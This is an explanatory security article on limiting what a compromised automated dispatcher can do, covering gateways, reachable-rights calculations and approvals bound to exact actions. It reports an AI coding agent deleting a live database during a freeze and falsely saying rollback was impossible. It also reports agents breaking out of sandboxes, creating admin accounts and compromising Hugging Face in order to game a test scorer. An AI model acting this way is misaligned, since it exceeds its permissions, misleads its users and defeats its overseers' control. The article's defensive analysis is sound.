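# Blast-radius analysis for a compromised dispatcher that holds credentials but cannot approve

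## What is a dispatcher, and what does it lack when it cannot approve?

A dispatcher, also called an executor, runner or worker, is an automated component that carries out requested actions with credentials it holds. A credential is a token, key or account that a system accepts as proof that its holder may act. Dispatchers usually hold several because they restart services, release new versions of software or move money on behalf of many people. Organisations commonly let a dispatcher act alone on small matters but reserve approval authority, the right to decide on consequential ones, for a person or another system. Blast-radius analysis estimates how much harm an attacker who has taken over the dispatcher could do before someone cuts off the access, given that the attacker still cannot approve anything.

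### The Replit incident

A July 2025 incident had the same structure, although no attacker was involved. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during the freeze. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, gives 1,206 executive records and counts eleven warnings in capital letters in the agent's instructions. After the deletion, the agent falsely stated that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

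Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed in a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is generated text, which is poor evidence of a cause.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time. SaaStr's team had never imagined that development and production shared a database. Any credential that allowed ordinary development work could therefore also delete the live records. UT Austin's lecture notes *Authorization you build* point out that the freeze existed only as instructions to the agent and did not restrict its credentials.

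Replit responded by changing the agent's credentials. According to its current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent's sessions and the published app now have separate database connections. The agent cannot modify the production database and can view live data only through a read-only copy. Changes to the live database's structure wait until the user publishes the app, when Replit flags those that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. None of these limits depends on how the agent interprets an instruction. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. That doubt seems fair, because the mode is of little use to someone who wants the agent to keep working on everything except the live data.

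A faulty dispatcher and a captured one can take the same actions, because the database checks their credentials, not their motives. They differ in what they attempt. An attacker would look for the most damaging action and try to hide it, whereas Lemkin's agent did its damage by mistake.

### Request, approval and execution

A request states an action that someone wants. An approval is a decision, by whoever holds the approval authority, that this particular action may go ahead. Execution is the step in which a component presents a credential to the target, the system that the action changes, and carries out the action. In Lemkin's project, one program did all three. It chose the command, treated it as acceptable and ran it, and no human saw the exact command beforehand.

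Deployment pipelines, which automatically release new code to a live service, usually separate request, approval and execution. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a developer's change triggers a job, which is the request. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a project's owner can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers for an environment such as production, and one of them must approve the job before it proceeds. A runner then executes it. The job cannot access the keys and passwords stored for that environment until it is approved, so an unapproved job has no credentials to present to the production servers.

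Owners can prevent people from approving deployments they started themselves, but they must turn this setting on. Administrators can bypass the rules by default, so a runner that held an administrator's credential could deploy without the reviewers' approval.

The division is older and stricter in payments. Fireblocks, whose software moves digital assets for businesses, separates initiating a transaction from approving it and from signing it. An approver cannot initiate transactions and needs no signing key. An application server can create a transaction, while a separate machine with different rights signs it. The signing machine is the dispatcher here, because its key moves the assets. A written authorisation policy determines which combinations of initiator, source, destination and signer the system allows. Fireblocks describes a process with a human at every step for large amounts, and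 one without humans for small withdrawals and internal transfers, where the same automated user may both initiate and sign. A company that chooses the automated process has decided that it can bear the loss if that user goes wrong.

The third case is the tool runner of an AI agent, the program that turns a model's output into real calls to other systems. In the scheme that UT Austin teaches, the agent prepares an exact statement of the intended effect, with targets, values, timing and the conditions that must still hold when it runs. The program executes the statement and records a receipt only after a human approves it. A request can fail for four separate reasons. Its fields may be malformed, or it may name a student or course that does not exist. A well-formed request may still ask for something the agent has no right to do, such as publishing grades, or for something the agent is permitted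 to do but no human has approved in that exact form.

An unattended system has an approval step only if someone has built one. Coding agents stop and ask before running a command, but those prompts belong to the harness, the software around the model in an interactive session, and they cover only the model's tool calls. When a program runs unattended at night and calls a university's grading system directly, that call is not a tool call, so no permission rule applies to it, and nobody is at the keyboard to approve it. The operating system's isolation can limit what running code touches, but it does not check whether a grade is correct.

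### Why the check must sit outside the dispatcher

An approval step is not enough if the dispatcher itself enforces it. In a common design, the dispatcher's own code takes a request, looks up whether someone approved it, and goes ahead if so. This works until an attacker takes control of the dispatcher, because they can then make its code skip the lookup.

A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let C be the set of actions that the targets accept from the dispatcher's credentials. Let A be the actions that someone has approved, and U the actions that need no approval. A dispatcher that works as intended carries out only the actions in

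C ∩ (A ∪ U),

that is, those which its credentials allow and which are either approved or exempt. Now suppose that the targets check the credential and nothing else. For a captured dispatcher the set of possible actions is simply C. A and U have dropped out, because the only component that ever consulted them now belongs to the attacker. Lemkin's freeze had in effect removed every change to live data from A and from U, while C still contained the deletion.

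A dispatcher that cannot approve changes may still be able to make unapproved ones. Its lack of approval authority limits it only when something other than the dispatcher checks the approval before the target changes.

That check is usually in one of two places. One is a gateway in front of the targets, which admits or refuses each action and which the dispatcher does not control. The gateway limits the captured dispatcher to C ∩ (A ∪ U) again if three conditions hold. Every route from the dispatcher to a target must pass through the gateway. The dispatcher must be unable to create an approval. It must also be unable to change the rules that determine which actions need one, because it could otherwise move an action into U, where no approval is needed.

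The other place is the store that hands out credentials, as with GitHub's environment secrets. Before an approval, C is empty, so an attacker who captures a runner gets no production credentials. Once a reviewer approves a job, the job receives a key that isn't limited to that job's work, and the set of possible actions is again the whole of C until someone withdraws the key. GitHub also warns that jobs on a customer's own machines do not run in an isolated container, even when they use protected environments, which suggests that something other than the approved job may also be able to read the secret. A gateway that checks each action separately is tighter, but it takes more work because someone has to configure it to interpret each action.

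A check inside the dispatcher is useful against mistakes. Nobody had taken over Replit's platform when Lemkin lost his records in July 2025. A few lines of ordinary code between the model and the database, refusing destructive commands during a freeze, would probably have saved them, and UT Austin lists such a policy check among the things missing that day. Owners should keep the internal check but not count on it when they work out what an attacker could do.

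The second objection is that a gateway only moves the problem, since an attacker can target the gateway instead. This is partly right, because whoever compromises the gateway can admit any action that the credentials allow. But the gateway is harder to compromise than the dispatcher. A dispatcher has to handle requests from many people, fetch and run code, and connect to a dozen systems. A gateway checks each action against a rule and an approval, then allows or rejects it. It can be small enough for a few people to review in full, and it has no need to run anyone else's code. The drawback is that deployments stop when the gateway is down, and an owner who dislikes that will be tempted to build a way to bypass it.

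### Where the ideas come from

These ideas predate AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out most of the vocabulary in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Its glossary includes a term for an approval step, "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to an object, so that a human has the chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

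Two of their design principles apply to dispatchers. Least privilege requires every program and user to work with only the rights the job needs, which limits the damage from accidents and attacks. In the notation above, it makes C smaller. Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because no single accident or breach of trust can open it. This is why a dispatcher should need an approval as well as a credential. Neither principle can replace the other. A dispatcher whose job includes deleting records needs the right to delete them, so least privilege cannot remove that right, and only a second key can guard against its misuse.

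Separation of duty comes from accounting. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), where they argued that businesses care less about secrecy than about fraud and error, and that they control both by dividing each transaction among different people. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises the payment. Clark and Wilson also restricted who may change the permissions. The division has to hold within each transaction rather than between job titles, so the same clerk may prepare vouchers in the morning and issue cheques in the afternoon, provided that no cheque pays a voucher which that clerk prepared. GitHub's optional ban on self-review is a rule of this kind. Without it, a developer who is also a listed reviewer can approve a deployment that they started.

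The last of the classical ideas is a failure called the confused deputy. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

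The compiler had not been broken into. It ran its own code correctly, but used its own rights on behalf of a user who did not have them. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters" because it acted partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, with no way to specify which applied to a given file. He found the obvious patches inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every file in the system directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to write there, and a list of forbidden names would need revising whenever the directory gained a file. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and prove the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could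 not have made the compiler write to it.

A dispatcher is a deputy of this sort because its job is to use its own rights on other people's requests. An attacker who confuses a dispatcher can only make it do what its existing code will do with a cleverly chosen request, while one who captures it can replace the code. Capture therefore allows everything that confusion does, and a limit that withstands capture also withstands confusion. So it makes sense to analyse the captured dispatcher even if its owner thinks a misleading request is much more likely.

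### An illustrative deployment

In this hypothetical deployment, a firm that sells an online service has eight relevant components. Engineers and monitoring programs place requests in a request queue. An approval service shows requests to the people entitled to decide on them and records their decisions. The tier policy assigns each action to a class and states what approval the class needs. It is kept in a separate repository from the dispatcher's code. The dispatcher takes requests from the queue and carries them out. A gateway sits between the dispatcher and its targets, which are the production services that customers use and the customer database. A run log records what the dispatcher did.

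| Tier | Actions | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reading | None |
| 1 | Restarting or rescaling services | None, up to 20 times an hour |
| 2 | Deploying a new version | One |
| 3 | Deleting records or changing keys | Two |

The tiers follow UT Austin's lecture, which sorts effects by how serious they are and whether they can be undone. It reserves two-person control or an emergency procedure for the irreversible ones. A restart is over in a minute. A bad deployment does harm, but the previous version can be restored. Deleted records may be gone, and a changed key can lock the owners out of their own systems.

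In an ordinary Tier 2 action, an engineer queues a request to deploy a new version of the billing service. A colleague reads the request in the approval service and approves it. The dispatcher picks up the request and sends the deployment to the gateway with its credential. The gateway checks the tier policy, which requires one approval for deployments, confirms with the approval service that this deployment has one, and lets it through. The dispatcher writes the result to the run log.

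The dispatcher's credentials cover all four tiers because it must be able to carry out any approved action, including deletions. Suppose an attacker captures the dispatcher at midnight, when no approvals are outstanding. If the production services and the database accepted the credentials alone, the attacker could deploy a doctored version of the billing service and delete every customer record before anyone woke up, and nothing would enforce the two approvals that Tier 3 requires. With the gateway in place, the attacker can only read (Tier 0) and perform at most 160 restarts or rescalings by 8 a.m. (Tier 1). That limit holds only if the gateway keeps the count, because an attacker could reset a counter inside the dispatcher.

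## How is the reach of a compromised dispatcher worked out?

The figure of 160 restarts by morning is based only on the rights the dispatcher started with. But an attacker can use some rights to gain others. For example, a program that can read a file can also read any password in it, and the password may open a system that nobody meant the program to access. The reachable set is the dispatcher's original rights plus every right an attacker can gain from them, directly or indirectly. An owner needs to know this set before estimating the blast radius.

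### What the attacker controls

Analysts assume that the attacker controls the dispatcher's code, memory and credentials. The attacker can then make the dispatcher send any message at any time and read every secret it has loaded, even one it needs for only a second. The attacker can also copy the credentials and use them from another machine, unless the systems that accept them check where a request comes from. Analysts therefore cannot treat anything the dispatcher reports about itself as evidence.

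At first, the attacker does not control the approvers, the gateway or the tier policy, and can gain control of them only through the dispatcher's own rights. The calculation checks whether those rights allow this.

A dispatcher can be compromised in at least four ways. The simplest is a stolen token, which gives the attacker the credential without the program. A poisoned dependency is a software package that someone has altered before the dispatcher loads it. It gives the attacker the code and everything the code can read. Injected instructions are commands hidden in a web page, email or document that an AI model reads while working. They steer the model and, through it, any tools it can call. Lastly, a model may act outside its task without an attacker.

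Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, write that injected instructions and tampered tools both work because the agent keeps its permissions after its understanding of the situation has been corrupted. An agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that blast radius depends on what an agent can do, so instructions such as Lemkin's code freeze do not change it.

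The owner seldom knows at first which of the four events has happened, so the analysis assumes total control, even though this is pessimistic if the most likely event is a stolen token. To study only a stolen token, the owner can run the same calculation with a shorter starting list.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Replit's agent ignored an instruction but used only a database connection it already had. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI obtained rights that nobody had given them, first inside OpenAI and then at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that August. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

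The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but it could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score.

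The agents discovered that the package service would reach outside addresses for them, which gave them access to the internet. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could read them. The next day agents uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's processing workers return its settings, including production credentials. By that afternoon they were running commands on a worker. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access to several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's service. In all, they ran code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

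Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, gives the same outline, although the company did not yet know whose agents had broken in. Its later forensic summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test. The agents did little harm relative to their reach because they were trying to pass a test. An attacker with other aims could have done more harm with the same administrative access.

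METR counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. Agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined it anyway. Hugging Face believes that they came to steal solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR relied on AI tools for much of the reading and describes those tools as often unreliable. Its findings about motive are therefore less certain than the record of what the agents reached, which Hugging Face could compare with its own logs.

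OpenAI gives a reason not to expect such behaviour from every deployed model. An internal research model that it had trained for persistence drove most of the activity. In tests after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the software and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT product. However, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack while running with reduced safeguards. Even if the figure is right, it affects the estimate of how often a dispatcher will be compromised without changing what a compromised dispatcher can reach.

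### Adding rights until nothing changes

The calculation begins with a list of the rights that the dispatcher holds. A right is an action together with the thing acted on, so "write" is too vague and "push to the pipeline repository" is about right. The list should come from the permission systems themselves, because design documents record only what someone intended. For each right, the analyst asks four questions:

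- Which credentials can its holder read?
- Which other identities run code that the holder can change?
- Which permissions can the holder grant, to itself or to a new account?
- Which services will act on the holder's request with rights of their own?

An identity here is the account under which a program runs. The events of summer 2026 supply a real case for each question.

At Hugging Face, the worker that processed datasets kept production credentials in its settings, so agents that could read the settings had the credentials. A token on one worker let them read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters, and with that secret they could list about 54 further destinations. Another agent took the temporary credentials of the machine underneath a worker, but it could read only details of that machine and of its own workload. Hugging Face's systems refused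 its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Because credentials found in much the same place can differ this much in reach, the analyst has to trace each one separately.

Changing code that another identity runs is easier to overlook. On 13 July the agents altered a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The repository's automatic workflow ran the altered code, although nobody merged it and it never reached production. Requiring a reviewer to approve every merge does not help when code runs before the merge.

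The power to grant permissions matters because it can be used to create access that outlasts the original credential. In June, agents at OpenAI obtained administrator rights over the package service and used them to create new administrator accounts. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Withdrawing only the stolen credential would leave such accounts in place.

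The package service is also the clearest case of a service acting on request. The sandboxes could not connect to the internet, but the service could, and the agents got it to connect for them. This made it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. OpenAI has since narrowed what it calls transitive paths, the routes to the outside through shared services and other connected systems.

Every answer may add rights to the list, and every new right raises the same four questions. The analyst repeats them until a full round adds nothing. Write R₀ for the rights on the first list, and write each way of gaining a right as a rule P → q, meaning that anyone who holds all the rights in P can obtain the right q. Then

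Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {q : some rule P → q has P ⊆ Rₖ},

and the reachable set is the first Rₖ that equals Rₖ₊₁. Nothing ever leaves the set. If there are N possible rights in the system, at most N − |R₀| rounds can add anything, and the order in which the analyst applies the rules does not affect the result.

P may contain more than one right, so reviewing permissions one at a time is not enough. OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into paths that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss.

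The reachable set also leaves out how fast and for how long a compromised dispatcher can act. A credential that expires in ten minutes may grant the same rights as one that lasts a year, so limits on rate and time reduce the harm without necessarily making the set smaller.

### The illustrative deployment, worked through

The hypothetical firm also has a deployment pipeline, an automated program that runs scripts from a pipeline repository. One of its jobs is to publish new versions of the tier policy to the gateway, so the pipeline's identity can write the policy. An engineer gave the dispatcher permission to push changes to that repository so that it could record a version number there after each deployment. Nobody thought of this as permission to change the tier policy.

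When an attacker captures the dispatcher, the list starts with six rights.

| Round | Rights added | Reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the queue; read approvals; restart or rescale services; run an approved deployment or deletion; append to the run log; push to the pipeline repository | The dispatcher holds them | 6 |
| 1 | Run code as the pipeline's identity | The pipeline runs whatever its repository contains | 7 |
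| 2 | Write the tier policy | The pipeline publishes the policy | 8 |
| 3 | Deploy without approval; delete without approval | The gateway follows the altered policy | 10 |
| 4 | None | | 10 |

The third round combines the power to write the policy with the dispatcher's existing credentials for deployments and deletions. The attacker can rewrite the policy so that neither action needs an approval, and the gateway, working correctly, then allows both. The attacker can also remove the limit of 20 restarts an hour, which is set in the same policy.

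The fourth round is empty only because the example gives the production services no rights useful to an attacker. A real billing service would have its own credentials, perhaps for a payment processor, and an attacker who could deploy a modified version of the service could read them.

Without the push right, the first round adds nothing and the set stays at five rights. The attacker can read, restart and rescale services, write to the log and carry out whatever people have approved. The estimate of 160 restarts by 8 a.m. still holds. Which rights the attacker gains matters more than how many, because only the set of ten includes deletion without approval.

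The firm could instead keep the push right and remove the pipeline's right to write the policy. That would leave seven rights and prevent unapproved deletion, but the attacker could still run code under a second identity and would gain any right later given to the pipeline. Removing the push right is safer, and the dispatcher can still record version numbers in a file that no other program executes.

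### What can be decided in general

The illustration was easy because its list of rights is short and fixed. Real systems create accounts, files and permissions while they run, and no general method can determine who could ever obtain which rights in such systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* for a model that records everyone's rights in a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The safety problem is to determine whether, starting from a given table, a subject can acquire a particular right to an object.

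This problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every system of this kind. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the cells represent the symbols in the machine's memory, and new subjects add memory as needed. The right in question leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether the right leaks could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

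In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, neither of which overturns its main result. The first was in the proof for a restricted case in which each command performs a single operation. That proof wrongly assumed that the analysis could treat rights as never being removed, and Tripunitara and Li supplied a correct one. The second was in the step from one version of the safety problem to another, which they showed is also undecidable.

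The error about accumulation matters here because the reachable-set procedure makes the same assumption. That assumption is safe as long as every rule depends only on rights the attacker has. But some permission systems also contain explicit denials, which override permissions. An attacker who can delete a denial gains a right by doing so, and the analyst therefore has to list the power to delete it as a separate right.

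Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for all systems, but algorithms can handle many particular ones. If a system never creates subjects or objects, and has s subjects, o objects and r kinds of right, its table has s × o × r possible entries and so 2^(s × o × r) possible states. That number may be huge, but it is finite, so a program could in principle check every state. If rights also only accumulate, commands can add at most s × o × r entries, and the round-by-round procedure finds every entry that can be added without checking every state.

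The take-grant model is a better-known restricted model that allows creation and is still easy to analyse. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* compares the 1976 proof with this model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the same year and for which an algorithm can decide the question in time proportional to the system's size. The model represents subjects and objects as points, and rights as labelled arrows between them. A subject with the "take" right over a point may copy any right that the point holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over a point may pass its own rights to it. Subjects may also give up rights and create new points without limit. Whether a right can spread still depends on whether certain kinds of path exist in the original graph, and a program can search for those quickly.

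In the take-grant model, reading a credential resembles "take", and setting up an administrator account resembles "grant". But the classic take-grant analysis assumes that every subject cooperates in passing the right along. If only the dispatcher is compromised, the other components do only their normal work, so the analysis may overstate what the attacker can get.

Permissions in cloud accounts and company directories are more complex than those in the take-grant model. They may depend on the time or a network address, and accounts may take on roles temporarily. An analyst can still get an answer by assuming that the attacker can meet every condition and keeps every right once gained, and by treating all the accounts the attacker could create as one account with every right the attacker could give it. These cautious simplifications ensure that the calculation always ends. It may find routes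 that don't work in practice, but if it finds no route to deletion, none exists, provided the analyst's list of rules is complete.

Shi and colleagues offer a separate undecidability proof, about behaviour instead of rights. They imagine an agent that simulates another program and carries out a forbidden deletion only if that program halts. No checker can determine for every such agent whether the deletion will happen. They conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern AI agents. The proof shows why an owner should not rely on predicting what a model will attempt, but the conclusion does not follow for a dispatcher behind a gateway. The reachable-set calculation assumes that the dispatcher will attempt everything and works out which attempts would succeed, so it does not depend on predicting behaviour. The gateway can refuse the deletion whether or not the other program halts.

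### Permission graphs and their gaps

One person can answer the four questions by hand for a small deployment, but a company with thousands of accounts needs software. BloodHound analyses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, and Principal Mapper analyses accounts on Amazon's cloud. Both tools collect the recorded permissions and build a graph whose points are accounts, groups or machines. A path of arrows from one point to another means that whoever controls the first may be able to gain control of the second. The analyst picks a starting point, such as the dispatcher's account, and the software finds everything the arrows lead to. The search may show that a helpdesk group can reset an administrator's password.

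Software also makes it practical to repeat the search whenever a permission changes. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap, and granting the push right in the illustration is one such change. Teams can rerun the search as part of their automated policy checks.

Each tool covers only the systems whose permissions it collects. The route in July 2026 ran from a public website through a data-processing worker to clusters, a private network and a code repository, so a graph of any one of these would have shown only part of the route. In the illustration, the firm's cloud account records the dispatcher's right to deploy, and its code-hosting service records the right to push. The path to the tier policy appears only after someone combines the two records.

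Another gap is that a permission graph records accounts and their permissions, but not every place where someone has left a copy of a key. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a part of the package service's storage that anonymous users could read. They used the keys to issue themselves new administrator credentials. To cover such cases, the analyst has to search files, logs and program settings for secrets, and add an arrow to the graph from everyone who can read each secret to the account it opens.

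Undocumented behaviour is harder to deal with. On 26 June the package service accepted a forged token and returned a valid one with administrator rights, because of a flaw that was new to OpenAI. The agents officially held an ordinary shared credential for installing packages, and no graph of documented permissions would have had an arrow from that credential to administrator. Hugging Face's processing workers had a comparable flaw that let part of a dataset's configuration make them run commands. In the illustration, the seemingly harmless right to append to the run log would amount to the right to run code if the program that displays the log had a flaw like that.

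Even when an owner finds and closes a route, another may lead to the same effect. After discovering the June break-in, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths that the agents had exploited. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were on the internet again through the same service. This mistake is easy to make with a permission graph because it shows named rights rather than the effects an owner cares about. No arrow leads from the five-right dispatcher to "take the billing service offline", but rescaling the service to zero copies would have that effect. It is better to start from the effects that the owner fears and work backwards to every right that could produce them.

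An inventory can't include undiscovered flaws, but an analyst can suppose that one exists. For each component that handles data from the dispatcher, the analyst adds the right to run code as that component and repeats the calculation. With the five-right dispatcher in the illustration, a flaw in the run log would let the attacker alter the record of what happened, but would not allow any new action against the targets. A flaw in the approval service would let the attacker invent approvals, and one in the gateway would make approvals unnecessary. Either would put the whole customer database within reach, so the firm should focus most of its testing on those two components.

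## How is an approval tied to one exact action?

Without the push right, the captured dispatcher in the illustration can still carry out whatever people have approved, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on what those approvals cover. Suppose a colleague approved the words "deploy the billing fix". That phrase doesn't specify which package to install, with which settings, on which servers or when, so the dispatcher chooses these details during the run. In the earlier notation, A now contains every action that fits the phrase, and the attacker can choose the most harmful one and still present a genuine approval.

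UT Austin gives the example of an agent that receives the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" together with live credentials. The values and recipients are determined only while the program is running, when a human can no longer object. Approving goals feels harmless in daily use because an honest dispatcher mostly makes sensible choices at that point.

### Six fields

The solution is to write the action out in full before anyone approves it. A request for the billing deployment would contain the operation, the target, the package, its settings, the number of copies to run, and the version that must still be running when the new one replaces it. The approval is a separate record about that request, with six fields.

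The digest of an action and its parameters is the main link between an approval and that action. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit digest, and any change to the file produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. The gateway computes the digest of the dispatcher's request and compares it with the one in the approval, so the attacker cannot swap the package or alter a setting after approval. Both sides have to write the request in the same order and format first, or a stray space would change the digest and cause a refusal.

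Some shipped products have failed to tie an approval to one exact action. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories, which are vendors' notices of flaws they have fixed, from the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something outside the approval even though nothing had changed since the approval. One OpenClaw flaw turned a user's "Allow Always" for one exact command into permission to run the same program with other arguments. Another OpenClaw approval covered the instruction to run a script but not the script's contents, which someone could rewrite later. A digest protects only the data used to compute it, so the request has to include a digest of every file that affects what the action does.

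The target needs its own field because the same package and settings may go first to a test system and then to production. Without that field, an approval for the test system would also work for production. The field must also always refer to the same thing. For example, a Claude Code user could approve a plugin at a fixed version, and Claude Code would instead install the latest code from a branch with the same name.

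The approver's identity lets the gateway apply the tier policy. The gateway can refuse an approval from the engineer who made the request, and it can check whether the two approvals for a deletion come from different people.

An expiry time stops an attacker from saving approvals for later use. A deployment that was sensible on Monday may reintroduce a known flaw if it runs on Thursday. The sample approval in UT Austin's lecture lasts 15 minutes, which is ample for an automated deployment, but an attacker who controls the dispatcher can still choose when to use the approval within that time.

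A single-use number, called a nonce, prevents the attacker from reusing an approval before it expires, so approval for one refund cannot be used to issue ten. The gateway must look up the number and mark it as used in one indivisible step, since it could otherwise accept both copies of a request that arrive together. If the reply to a successful deployment is lost, an honest dispatcher will try again, and the gateway should return the earlier result instead of deploying twice.

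Finally, the approval service signs all the other fields together, using a key that the dispatcher cannot access. The signature matters when the approval reaches the gateway through the dispatcher, which could otherwise extend the expiry time or forge a new approval. UT Austin's sample record has no signature, which is safe if the gateway fetches the record directly from the approval service over a connection that the dispatcher cannot alter.

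Write r for the action and its parameters as the dispatcher presents them, x for the target it wants to change, and H for the digest function. The approval contains a digest d, a target g, an approver p, an expiry time e and a single-use number n, with a signature s over all five. At time t the gateway admits the action only if

H(r) = d, x = g, t < e, n is unused, s is valid, and the tier policy accepts p.

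Each approval now adds one action to A, and only until it expires.

### One deployment, from request to receipt

In the illustration, an engineer asks at 14:00 to replace version 4.1 of the billing service with version 4.2. The approval service computes the digests, and a colleague grants an approval at 14:02 that expires at 14:17. At 14:05 the dispatcher presents the package, the request and the approval to the gateway. The table compares the approved values with the values after an attacker changes one byte of the package. The digests are made up and much shorter than real ones.

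| Field | Colleague's approval | Captured dispatcher's version |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Deploy | Deploy |
| Target | Billing service, production | Billing service, production |
| Package digest | 9f3a…c1 | 41d7…08 |
| Settings digest | 6be0…52 | 6be0…52 |
| Copies | 6 | 6 |
| Version that must still be running | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Digest of action and parameters | b260…7e | e85c…19 |

The changed byte might be one digit of the account that receives payments. The change alters the package's digest and therefore the digest of the whole action, so the gateway refuses the request. The attacker could instead send the altered package with the old package digest, so the gateway has to compute the package's digest from the bytes it receives. It must also pass those same bytes to the production servers. If the servers fetched another copy from shared storage, the attacker could replace that copy.

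Nothing runs after a refusal. UT Austin recommends that the system report why it stopped and what state it found, and prepare a new request without executing it. The system must never treat an approver's unavailability as consent. The firm should also investigate, because a properly working dispatcher would rarely present a package that differs from the approved one.

If the package is unaltered, the gateway confirms that version 4.1 is still running, marks the single-use number as used and lets the deployment through. The gateway, not the dispatcher, then writes a receipt. In UT Austin's scheme, the receipt includes digests of the request and of the state the approver saw, the predicted effects, and a way to undo them, all recorded before the action. At execution, the system adds the approver, the single-use number, the rechecked conditions and the credential's scope. It adds the observed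 effects afterwards. An auditor can then compare the approved package with the one running on the billing servers.

### When the facts change after the check

The gateway's check at 14:05 confirms only what was true at 14:05. A colleague may spot a mistake and withdraw the approval a second later, or an emergency repair may replace version 4.1 while the package is on its way. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

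The other five advisories in Santos-Grueiro's collection, including the one about the rewritten script, concern approvals that stayed valid after this kind of change. OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy. Cursor kept accepting an approved entry for an external tool after someone had edited the command inside it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the classification is the author's own, so the collection is poor evidence of how common such flaws are, though it is good evidence that released products have them.

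Rechecking everything just before the action leaves less time for the facts to change unnoticed. UT Austin advises this and requires a new request if anything has changed. However, the facts can still change between the recheck and the write.

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, moves the decisive check into the operation that changes the target. A database can lock a record, confirm that the approval is still valid and write the change before it releases the lock. Anyone who wants to withdraw the approval or alter the record has to wait until the write is over. The gateway's earlier check still turns away hopeless requests, but the target makes the final decision. It can demand five kinds of evidence:

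- **Grant:** a live approval that covers this exact action.
- **Premise:** the facts behind the approval, such as the version now running, still hold.
- **Dependency:** any step that had to finish first, such as testing, has finished.
- **Binding:** the action about to take effect is the one in the approval.
- **Eligibility:** nobody has cancelled the job or closed the route that the request came through.

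Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the owner decides which of the others an action needs.

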